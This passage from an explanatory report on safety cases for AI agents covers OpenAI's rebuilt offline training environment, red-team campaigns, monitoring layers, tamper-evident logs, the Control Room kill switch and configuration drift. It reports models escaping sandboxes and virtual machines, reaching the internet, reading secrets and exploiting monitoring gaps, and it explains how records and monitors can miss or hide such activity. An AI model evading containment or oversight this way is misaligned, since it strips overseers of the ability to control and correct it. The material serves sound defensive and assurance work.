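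| Network configuration analysis, such as Batfish | Settings of routers, firewalls and cloud networks | No packet can get from one machine to another | Devices follow the model, and no service relays data |
| Reachability over accounts and services | The results of the other analyses, with an inventory of relays, credentials and jobs | No chain leads from the agent to a forbidden target, or how many services must fail first | The inventory is complete |
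| Penetration tests and red-teaming | The running system or a copy of it | A route exists, if the testers find one | The testers are at least as able as the agent |

All of these results describe the system on the day of the analysis, and a later change of settings can invalidate them.

### OpenAI's October redesign

On 23 October OpenAI described how it had rebuilt its training environment after the July and September incidents. Its main change was to remove the model's need for the internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but they use them in an "offline world" of stored web pages. They may communicate only with other authorised agents. This applies least privilege to the whole network, because if a model can learn to search the web from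 stored pages, it does not need a live connection.

OpenAI lists several barriers around this world: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and outer limits on the network and cloud accounts that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one, so a program that breaks out of its sandbox should still be inside the simulation. Diario TI also reports identity controls, traffic filters, divisions within the network and a mechanism that stops a run when it detects dangerous activity. After the September incident, OpenAI also restricted the name service to approved addresses and types of request.

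OpenAI did not cut every connection. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has questioned whether physically separating the data centres would be worthwhile. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes his view that researchers would have to be stationed at data centres around the world.

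OpenAI cannot claim that "no path leads to the internet" if services in its cluster have outside connections. Its stated requirement is narrower. It must always be able to prevent a model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". The September agent could only send questions to a chatbot through the name service, which might not count as "arbitrary" access, yet OpenAI paused its most capable models because of it. A safety case would have to specify how much limited access is acceptable.

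### Weaknesses in almost every service

OpenAI tested the new environment by having teams of agents, running on its strongest cyber models, attack isolated copies of it. Diario TI reports that the agents received code and configuration details. They tried to reach an outside server, cross internal boundaries, and pass information between environments that were meant to be separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

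OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is making a request). According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors.

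The finding affects how much removing services helps. If each of n services independently has a usable weakness with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, cutting twelve services to four lowers that chance from 46% to 19%. With p at 90%, four services still leave a chance of 99.99%, so removing services helps very little unless all of them are removed. These values of p are illustrative, and the agents knew more about the system than a model in training normally would. But if almost every service has a weakness that a strong model can find, the safety case has to rely on the barriers between each service and the internet.

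The agents also escaped from virtual machines and exchanged information between machines that were supposed to be isolated. The information passed through hardware the machines shared, not a network connection, so neither Batfish nor the graph of services would have included the path. OpenAI fixed the escapes and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library that many programs include, which shows how weak the assumption of bug-free software can be. Diario TI reports that developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone recognised it as a security problem, but did not release a fixed version until 21 October. For about eight months, a company could have installed the latest version, checked it against every list of known vulnerabilities, and still had the flaw.

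According to OpenAI's summary of the campaign, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a weaker result than finding no route, because there could still be routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The containment claim therefore depends partly on monitoring, which needs some of the connections that weakened containment. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it means OpenAI can't present containment and monitoring as separate protections. OpenAI also reported these results itself, and Diario TI notes that public records of the fixes support only part of its account.

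### What a failed attack is worth

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system. Red-teaming is usually broader and may imitate a particular attacker, such as a capable model. Both cover things that formal analysis leaves out, because the testers face the real system, including its bugs, forgotten machines and shared hardware. Two of OpenAI's most important findings, the vulnerable services and the communication between isolated machines, were problems that a policy or network analysis assumes do not exist.

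A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only what the testers tried, while a solver that finds no counterexample covers every request that the policy could allow. Its strength as evidence also depends on how good the testers are. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that an unknown route out exists, and its testers would find such a route with probability d. If they find nothing, the probability that a route exists falls to (1 − d)/(2 − d). This is 47% for weak testers with d = 10% and 9% for strong ones with d = 90%, though the company may receive identical reports from both.

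The company can estimate d by planting faults in a copy of the system. For example, it might open ten paths or permissions that should not exist, without telling the testers, and count how many they find. Ten is a small sample, so the estimate will be imprecise. It will also tend to be too high, because a planted firewall mistake is probably easier to find than an undiscovered flaw in a vendor's product. It is still much better than judging the testers by their fees.

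OpenAI's agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, according to Diario TI. This could mean that few were left, or that these models had found all they could. Agents built on the same models are likely to overlook the same things, so adding more may not show which is true. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in how well they carry over to new models. A proof that the agent's account can write only to the billing repository holds for any model that uses the account, however capable, as long as the policy stays the same and the service enforces it. A failed red-team attack supports the safety case only for models no better at finding routes than the testers were. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made that red-teaming part of the safety cases that decide whether training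 can proceed. Each new model needs a new red-team result from attackers at least as strong as it is, which is difficult when the model in training is the strongest one the company has.

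## Can the logs be trusted to show what happened?

OpenAI's red team found no route to the internet that its agents could easily use without the monitors noticing, a result that counts for little if the monitors had incomplete records to read. Claim 4 in the coding agent's safety case has the same dependence, because an engineer can't stop a run that nothing has reported. Companies tend to compress all this into one reassurance, "if something went wrong, we would know". It contains four claims:

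- The system records the event.
- Nobody can change or delete the record unnoticed.
- A person or program reads the record.
- A response follows in time to limit the harm.

Any one of them can be false while the others are true:

| Claim that fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Recording | The repository service refuses the agent's attempts to change the payroll code, but logs only the changes it accepts |
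| Integrity | The agent has the engineers' role, which includes the right to delete log records, and removes the record of its own refusals |
| Reading | Anthropic's models broke into outside systems from April, and the logs were good enough to reconstruct it in July, but nobody had been reading them |
| Response | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September run within 15 minutes and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run went on for another two and a half hours |

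If each of the four claims holds 95% of the time and they fail independently, all four hold 81% of the time. The figure is higher if the claims tend to fail together, as when a log store outage removes both the record and the alarm, but it can't exceed 95%.

### Does every event reach the log?

A missing record is hard to spot because the log looks the same as if the event had never happened. A record may be missing because the service doesn't log that kind of event, because the agent program held the record in memory and lost it when the sandbox shut down, or because the log store dropped it when busy.

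Testers can measure the loss by creating a known set of events, which engineers call seeding. For claim 4.1, they might write a script that makes 300 uniquely labelled requests that the repository service should refuse, then search the log store and count the missing labels.

Finding all 300 doesn't show that the loss rate is zero. The formula for clean tests of a model applies here too. With n independent events and none missing, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate p is the value at which a clean result becomes a one-in-twenty event, so solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

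p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 events and none missing, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the service refuses 2,000 requests a year, up to 20 of them could go unrecorded and the test result would still be unsurprising. If one of the 300 is missing, the limit rises to about 1.6%, but the testers also have a particular lost record to trace, which is probably worth more to them than the number.

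A low limit is much easier to reach here than it was for models because the events are quick to generate. A script can make 3,000 refused requests overnight and bring the limit down to 0.1%.

However, the bound applies only to the mix of events that the testers seeded, so 300 events spread evenly over four services give 75 each and a limit of 4% for any one service. The trials also have to be independent. If the log store loses records only during the month-end billing run, 300 events on a quiet afternoon amount to little more than one trial. The bound also covers only accidental loss, not loss that occurs because an agent finds a gap and keeps using it. The monitoring gap that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI was of that sort, and seeding ordinary events would probably have missed it.

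Each service can also number its records in order, so that a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that a record was lost on the way to the store. Numbering can't reveal an event that the service never recorded, so the company also needs a separate record for comparison. For example, it can compare the agent program's own list of the actions it attempted with the repository service's list. OpenAI does something similar for sensitive work, comparing an agent's transcript with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

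### Has anyone changed the record?

An append-only store accepts new records but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted. This protection is usually a permission setting, so an administrator may be able to turn it off. Write-once storage is stricter because the storage service blocks every change until a set period ends, including changes by administrators in its strictest modes.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts. According to the Indian Express, the purpose is to make incident investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. The technique isn't specific to training, so the company with the coding agent could use it now.

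When a company can't rule out changes to its logs, it has to rely on detecting them, usually with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

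hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits record 500, then h₅₀₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. But an intruder who controls the whole log can edit the record and simply recompute the rest of the chain. The company therefore has to copy the latest hash at intervals to a place that the intruder can't reach. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour without contradicting a saved hash.

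Checking one old record against the latest hash means recomputing every link since, which could take a million steps. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The system hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains, called the root. To check record 3 in a log of eight, an auditor who already has the root needs three other hashes: one for record 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for records 5–8. The auditor uses these and record 3 to compute the root and see whether it matches.

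Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the check. A log of a million records (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see the other 999,999 records to check one, which matters if they contain customers' data. A proof of similar length can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged.

A hash chain or tree cannot prove that every event was recorded, or that a record was true when it arrived. If the repository service doesn't log refusals, for example, the tree over its records will still verify. The hashes protect a record only once the store receives it, so anything that controls the agent program before then can leave a record out or send a false one.

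This is a weakness in agents that people run on their own machines. Agents like the four that Pirch and colleagues studied can extend themselves, in some cases by modifying their own code. If one of them kept its log as an ordinary file on the same machine, only the weak file controls described earlier would protect the log from the agent's own file-writing tools. Such a log would be little better than none for a safety case. The simplest remedy is to have a separate service receive the records and to allow the agent's account only to add to them.

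### Is anyone reading?

Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do, so the review has to be mostly automatic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains in more detail. Classifiers that need little compute first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags a problem, an investigating agent goes through the full history and can run code to test an explanation. The most serious cases go to a person.

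OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers passed. This is a sensible way to find what they miss, but it is much better at catching repeated behavior than single events. If the classifiers miss something that happens only once, as the July break-in to Hugging Face did, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If they miss something that happens k times, the chance of sampling it at least once is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which exceeds 50% at k = 14 and reaches 95% at k = 59.

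The classifiers are so sensitive that OpenAI skips them for frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, and sends all of that activity straight to the reviewer. The reviewer reads it at the end of each turn, or when the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the July break-in early, based on a replay of the recorded activity. Business Today reports that in the replay the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no outside group has published a validation of it. A replay can test whether monitors detect an attack in the logs, but not whether the logs are complete. If the crucial hour had been missing from the July logs, it would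 have been missing from the replay too. Simulated attacks, which OpenAI also uses, are closer to seeding, because the testers know independently of the logs what the attacker did.

Staff who read the logs can also miss a real problem when most alerts are false. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 100 false alerts a day along with any true ones.

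### How long until the run stops?

OpenAI set out two time limits in August. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, and the 30-minute rule for responders described earlier then applies to the most serious alerts.

If the August rule had been in force on 19 July, and staff had treated the 12:03 alert as highest priority, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

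The September run showed that OpenAI's mechanism for stopping jobs didn't work reliably. On 9 November the company announced a replacement in *Control Room*. Every research job gets an identifier, which it must include in each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with the central Control Room service before answering and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI says it takes at most 35 seconds from the stop instruction until the job can make no further progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a caching layer. Engines store a recent permission for a short time instead of checking on every request, so a stopped job can continue until its stored permission expires.

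The design has much in common with Leveson's safety valve. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is scattered and changes often, while the engines share a few uniform code paths. The check works even if the agent and the researcher's program don't cooperate. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that at launch this applied only to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days, and that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. It has to look for them because Control Room can't stop a model on an engine that bypasses it, just as a log can't record events from a service that doesn't write to it.

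Refusing further output doesn't undo what the agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If the coding agent had started a script that copies files, the script could finish without the model. To claim that it can stop harm, and not only output, a company would also have to shut down the sandbox and cancel the agent's credentials, and then measure how long it takes to complete all three steps.

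The 35 seconds also come at the end of a longer wait. Here are the limits that OpenAI has published:

| Step | Limit | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads the activity | 30 minutes between checks | A goal that OpenAI is moving towards |
| Alert goes out | 30 minutes after the activity surfaces | OpenAI's target |
| Staff dismiss the alert or pause the work | 30 minutes | OpenAI's rule for the highest-priority alerts |
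| Model output ends | 35 seconds after the instruction | OpenAI's stated maximum |

Added together, the limits allow about an hour and a half, though real incidents may go faster or slower. In September the monitors took under 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, both well within the limits. The next two and a half hours were about nine-tenths of the total. A faster switch wouldn't have settled the staff's doubts about whether to stop the run, but Control Room also lets the monitoring system send the stop instruction without waiting for a person, which might have stopped the run sooner.

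All of these figures come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has disclosed no independent test of the mechanism and hasn't said how often it has used the mechanism or how many false alerts have led to a stop. The September times are the best evidence because they describe a real event, though only one.

The company with the coding agent can measure its own response with drills, but it would need many of them. If engineers stop the run within 15 minutes in all of 20 drills, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 14%. Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 drills without a failure, including some at night. Automating the stop takes less work, and the company can then test it with seeded events like any other component.

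### What the records cost

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between kinds of work. It didn't say what share of its total compute goes to monitored inference, so outsiders can't work out how much monitoring adds overall. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would add 2% to the total, and if it were half, 10%. The share has probably grown, because OpenAI said in November that it monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

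Storing the records is a smaller problem. If the coding agent makes 2,000 runs a day and each leaves a 5-megabyte transcript, a year of transcripts takes up less than 4 terabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's full message history holds tool results and intermediate reasoning, and may include sensitive data that the user was never meant to see. A log of everything the agent read is therefore likely to be more sensitive than anything it produced.

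If a customer's bank details end up in a transcript in write-once storage, the company can't delete them when the customer asks. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key before storing it, and destroy the key on request. The hashes still match because the encrypted text hasn't changed, but nobody can read it any more.

OpenAI has announced a different compromise for customers who don't want it to keep their data. OpenAI Global Affairs' *pacing our model development* describes a preview of Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems analyse customers' content without giving staff access, discard it and keep only narrow signals of any abuse they detect. The content itself may stay on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. This protects privacy well, but it relies heavily on the automated systems catching abuse the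 first time. Anthropic found its April incidents in July by going back to records that nobody had thought suspicious at the time. Under an arrangement like OpenAI's, Anthropic could have done that only if the customer had kept the content and agreed to share it.

The log store also becomes a target for attack, because it holds every agent's traces and anyone who can change it can hide whatever else they do. It also needs connections to everything it records. Logging was one of the services that OpenAI kept connected in its new training environment, and almost all of those services had weaknesses. The safety case should therefore include the store within the system boundary and make specific claims about who can reach it and what it can reach.

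### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Some systems will be legally required to keep logs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists record-keeping among the EU AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Other parts of the Act require companies to keep the logs for at least six months and to arrange human oversight.

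The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had delayed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Of the four claims, Article 12 mainly covers the one about recording. It sets no limit on how many events a system may lose and doesn't require write-once storage or hashes, so a provider could probably comply with a plain text file that its administrators can edit. The duty wouldn't apply to the coding agent, because writing billing software isn't a high-risk use under the Act.

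Punzi and colleagues are most concerned about companies that build a high-risk system on someone else's model. Such a company is responsible for compliance, but the model's vendor holds much of the technical information. Logging is one of the company's easier duties, since it can record every request it sends and every answer it receives without the vendor's help. But if the vendor updates the model without notice, a candidate's logged score may change from one week to the next with nothing in the log to explain why.

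## How does a safety case stay true when the configuration changes?

When a vendor updates a model without notice, one of the system's settings changes. The permissions, network rules and log store in the coding agent's safety case also depend on settings, so a configuration fault can make any claim in the tree false. Configuration also changes faster than almost anything else in a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, suggests assessing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, but lists configuration among the matters that need continuous automated monitoring.

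A safety case shows that a claim is true under particular settings. To keep relying on it, the company needs either the same settings or a reason why the differences don't matter. Suppose engineers change 20 settings a day, and each change has a 1% chance of affecting something the case depends on. The chance that no change has done so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after five working days and about 2% after twenty. These numbers are invented, but if a company changes its settings often, its safety case will probably be out of date within weeks.

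A safety case can stop being true without anything breaking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists updated software dependencies, network changes and new authority policies among the reasons a deployment claim "can lapse without an obvious failure". Meanwhile, people go on relying on the old case. AISI gives the example of an incident team that consults the safety case written at release to decide whether existing safeguards are good enough. If the settings have changed since then, the team may get the wrong answer during an emergency.

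### From a baseline to attestation

The baseline configuration is the recorded settings for which the company made the safety case. For the coding agent, it would include the permissions of every account the agent can act through, the network rules, each service's outgoing connections, the branch from which the company builds the live software, and the sandbox's software image. The record should identify the image by its hash, because a label such as "latest" may later refer to a different image. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, would also record the model, its instructions and memory, and the monitoring settings behind each piece of evidence.

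A baseline lets reviewers check the claim that a setting has always been that way. If it doesn't include a network path that someone opened for a weekend migration, nobody can later defend that path as part of the design. But a baseline also preserves any mistake that was present on the day of the review. Hardening standards, which are published lists of secure settings, can catch some of these mistakes, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends applying them to servers and deployment environments. General standards don't cover company-specific settings, such as which branch the company builds from.

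Many companies keep their cloud settings in files, and a tool such as Terraform changes the cloud to match, a practice called infrastructure as code. To change a setting, someone edits a file and a colleague reviews the edit. The file's history shows who approved a setting, or that nobody did, so engineers can check instead of assuming that somebody must have.

A safety case that checks only the configuration files misses changes that people make elsewhere. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews at a major cloud provider. Engineers there bypassed the files during incidents, when they needed an immediate fix, and while tuning performance, because clicking a button is much quicker than writing and deploying code for every trial. Settings can also diverge from the files without anyone bypassing them. *RIVA* (2026) describes automatic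 scaling that alters parameters, and bugs that create a cloud resource with a missing attribute and no error message.

The files that configure an AI agent's sandbox also belong in a repository that the agent can't write to. If they are in the billing repository, the agent can propose changes to its own network rules, and an inattentive reviewer may approve them.

Before the tool applies a change, a program can check it against written rules, such as "no agent's role may include the right to merge". This catches changes that break a rule even when a reviewer thinks they are harmless. If an engineer widens the agent's role so that it can delete old branches, and the wider role also includes the right to merge, the program will flag it. The program won't catch a danger that no rule covers. It can also contain the same wrong assumption as the change it is checking, as CrowdStrike's checker did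 when it expected an input that didn't exist.

Drift is a difference between the running settings and the baseline configuration. A drift tool reads the running settings at intervals and reports any differences, which tests the assumption that the approved settings are in force. It does not report a wrong setting if the baseline contains the same error, so it would have caught the misconfigured name service behind OpenAI's September incident only if the recorded setting was correct. It can also miss a brief change. If the tool runs once a day, a path that someone opens for three hours has a 3/24 chance, about 12%, of being open when the tool runs. The cloud provider's log of setting changes can show most of the brief changes the tool misses.

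Drift tools also produce a lot of alerts, which operators learn to ignore. *tfdrift* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) sorts drift into four levels of risk. In a test on more than 150 workspaces (separately managed sets of cloud resources), filtering by level removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. If 50 of a company's 1,000 alerts mattered, the filter would leave 270 alerts, including 47 of those 50. That is a good trade for an overworked team, but nobody would read the other three alerts that mattered.

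The levels also depend on the type of resource and the attribute that changed, not on the safety case. Most general schemes would rate a renamed branch as trivial, even though it makes claim 2.2 false, so the company should derive its own levels from the claim tree. When the tool finds drift, undoing the change automatically is risky because it may be an emergency fix that is keeping a service running. Pausing the agent while someone decides whether to undo the change will usually do less harm.

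A drift tool relies on what each machine reports about itself. Attestation instead proves that the machine is running the approved version. In the software form, the build system signs each image's hash, and machines start only images with a valid signature. In the hardware form, a chip records hashes of the software as the machine starts and signs them with a key that the software can't read. A separate service then compares the hashes with the approved values.

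Attestation detects when someone has replaced a machine's approved software, but not when the approved software itself has a flaw. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July was a genuine product, so attestation would probably have passed it at startup. Attestation also doesn't usually cover settings that a program loads after it starts.

### One new package source

Suppose the billing team needs a tax library that a vendor publishes only in its own package registry. An engineer adds the registry to the mirror's sources, which takes one line in a settings file, and a colleague approves the change. The rule checks pass because they forbid outside connections from the sandbox but don't cover the mirror. The company updates the baseline, the running settings match it, and the mirror runs the approved software version. All five methods have worked, but part of the safety case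 is now out of date.

To find out which part, the company can use Srivastava's scheme, which records the components each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each dependency is. A change may have no effect on the evidence, require a review (a person confirms that the evidence still holds), require a new test, or invalidate the evidence. The effect depends on both how critical the dependency is and how large the change is. A major change to a critical dependency invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a patch requires only a review.

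| Part of the case | What the new source changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: The agent's account can write only to the billing repository | Nothing | Stands |
| 1.2: The agent cannot obtain other credentials | The registry requires a login, which the mirror now stores | Search the mirror again |
| 1.3: No job set off by the agent can write to another product's code | Nothing, because the accounts have the same rights | Stands |
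| 2.1 and 2.2: The agent cannot merge, and merging waits for the tests | Nothing | Stand |
| 3.1: The sandbox connects only to the four services | Nothing | Stands |
| 3.2: None of the four services passes the agent's data outside | The mirror now contacts another company | Evidence invalid |
| 4.1 and 4.2: The log store receives refusals, and an engineer can end the run | Nothing | Stand |
| The argument that claims 1 and 2 prevent unapproved code from running live | Approved changes can now bring in the vendor's code | Review |

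Seven of the nine lowest-level claims still hold. Claim 3.2 is no longer supported, because its evidence was a list of outgoing connections that is now incomplete. Someone has to find out what the mirror sends to the registry and what the registry could send back, and repeat the earlier red-team tests of the mirror.

The argument about unapproved code is less obvious. When the agent proposes using the tax library, the engineer sees only the package's name, not the thousands of lines of code behind it. This was already true of public packages, so the company has to decide whether it trusts the vendor as much as its existing source. If both sources offer a package with the same name, the mirror might supply the wrong one. The company can reduce both problems by recording the hash of every package it accepts, so that the tests and the live software use exactly that code.

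The scheme is only as reliable as the declared dependencies. If those for claim 3.2 had included the network rules but not the mirror's sources, the change would have gone unnoticed. As a partial safeguard, Srivastava requires a new test after any change larger than a patch for evidence with no declared dependencies, but not for evidence with an incomplete list, which is the more likely mistake. Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent and says that nobody has validated it empirically.

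*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts goals into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change, then redoes the invalid and uncertain ones in an order based on cost and importance to safety. Here, searching the mirror for stored passwords might take an hour, while working out what it sends to the vendor might take a week. The company could delay the change for that week, or it could put the new source on a second mirror for the other teams and leave the agent on the old one. The second option requires another server but keeps all nine claims valid.

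*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes adjusting what an agent may do whenever the basis for trusting it changes. Its experiments covered unrelated changes and changes that clearly affected the agent's authority, but not changes that warrant review but leave the agent's authority the same. Many real changes, possibly including this one, are of that last kind.

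### When the case lapses

The person who signs the safety case should state in advance what would end it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that an operational safety case needs explicit conditions under which it stops holding, and that without a way to maintain its validity even a well-built case "degrades silently". For the coding agent, the conditions might be these:

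| Condition | What lapses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four services makes an outgoing connection that is not in the baseline | Claim 3 | The agent's runs stop until a reviewer has assessed the connection |
| An account that the agent can act through gains a permission | Claims 1 and 2 | The agent's runs stop until someone removes or justifies it |
| The merge rule changes, or the company builds from a different branch | Claim 2 | The agent may work, but nobody merges its changes |
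| The drift check has not succeeded for 24 hours | Every claim that relies on the baseline | The agent's runs stop |
| A vendor announces a serious flaw in a service the case relies on | Every claim that cites the service | The agent's runs stop until the company has a patch, or shows that the agent cannot reach the flaw |
| Twenty approved changes to the baseline, or 90 days, have passed since the last full review | The whole case | Reviewers go through the tree again |

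A program or an engineer can tell whether each of these has happened, but couldn't tell whether a condition like "the system changes materially" had been met. The condition on the drift check counts a missing report as a failure, since a broken tool wouldn't report drift. The last condition covers the accumulation of changes that are each too small to matter alone, which Srivastava's register doesn't model.

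The company chooses the numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification for AI, whereas financial auditors have materiality thresholds. If the conditions are too strict, staff who see the agent stop twice a week for no good reason will look for a way to override the rule.

Developers' public commitments are much coarser. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses whether to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. That may suit a model report, but a company's network rules could change many times in six months.

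### Dynamic safety cases

Reviewing the case by hand after every change is tedious, and teams tend to fall behind. *AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a company that sells assurance services, describes how people update manually maintained assurance cases only sporadically, until the cases no longer represent the system. A dynamic safety case tries to prevent this by connecting claims to live measurements, so that a bad reading prompts people to recheck the claim it concerns.

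Dynamic safety cases come from aviation. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced them in 2015 in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI, proposing a system that would partly automate the revision of a safety case over time. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal links claims to the state of the system through arguments that software can check, and Cârlan's team demonstrated it on a safety case about cyber capabilities.

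The measurements are called safety performance indicators, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. An indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim, and crossing the threshold means the claim has been violated. Leading indicators give early warning, while lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred. For claim 3.2, a leading indicator would be the number of outgoing connections missing from the baseline, with a threshold of zero, and a lagging indicator would be the number of customer records found outside the company.

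The harder question is how much one bad reading should count. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate belief in a claim from r good observations and s bad ones as

b = r / (r + s + 2).

After 300 days without an unlisted connection, belief in claim 3.2 would be 300/302, or 99.3%. If an unlisted connection appeared the next day, simple counting would lower it only to 300/303, or 99.0%, even though the claim might now be false. Herd and colleagues therefore propose a method that combines the counts with an immediate penalty for a violation, while good readings raise confidence gradually. They tested it in simulation on software that detects traffic cones.

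A sliding measure of confidence suits a cone detector, which always misses some cones, better than it suits most infrastructure claims. The claim "No service passes the agent's data outside" allows no exceptions, so one confirmed violation refutes it and the conditions in the table above should apply at once. Going 300 days without detecting a violation also proves little, because the monitor may have been unable to detect the connection that mattered.

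*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, says that there should never be an invalid safety argument after deployment. Indicators alone can't guarantee that, because they can detect a violated claim only after it has become false. Only checks that run before a change takes effect can prevent this gap, but they miss what nobody thought to write down, so a company needs both checks and indicators.

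Automation also makes it easy to update the document without anyone understanding the update. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated material can appear coherent without supporting real human understanding. If software rewrites the argument for claim 3.2 whenever the mirror's sources change, the text will always be current, even if no engineer has asked what the mirror sends to the vendor.

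### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

Indicators need software to collect them, and installing that software changes the configuration. In December 2024, such a change took down all of OpenAI's services for hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that neither a security incident nor a product launch caused the outage.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does the work, such as running models. To monitor its control planes better, OpenAI deployed a new telemetry service to collect measurements from them. The service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request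 grew in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grew with the square of that number, so a cluster ten times as large had a hundred times the load.

That explains why the test the day before had found nothing. OpenAI had tried the service on a staging cluster, a test copy too small to show the problem. It had also checked how much processing power and memory the service would use in every cluster, but not the load it would put on the control planes.

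Machines in the clusters find one another through a name service that depends on the control plane. Each machine stored recent answers, so nothing seemed wrong until those answers expired over the next 20 minutes. By then the rollout had gone almost everywhere. Alerts fired at 3:13 pm. By 3:16, when customers began to notice, engineers had found the cause, but they could not remove the telemetry service because that required the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. The engineers shrank clusters, blocked new requests and added capacity until they regained access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 pm.

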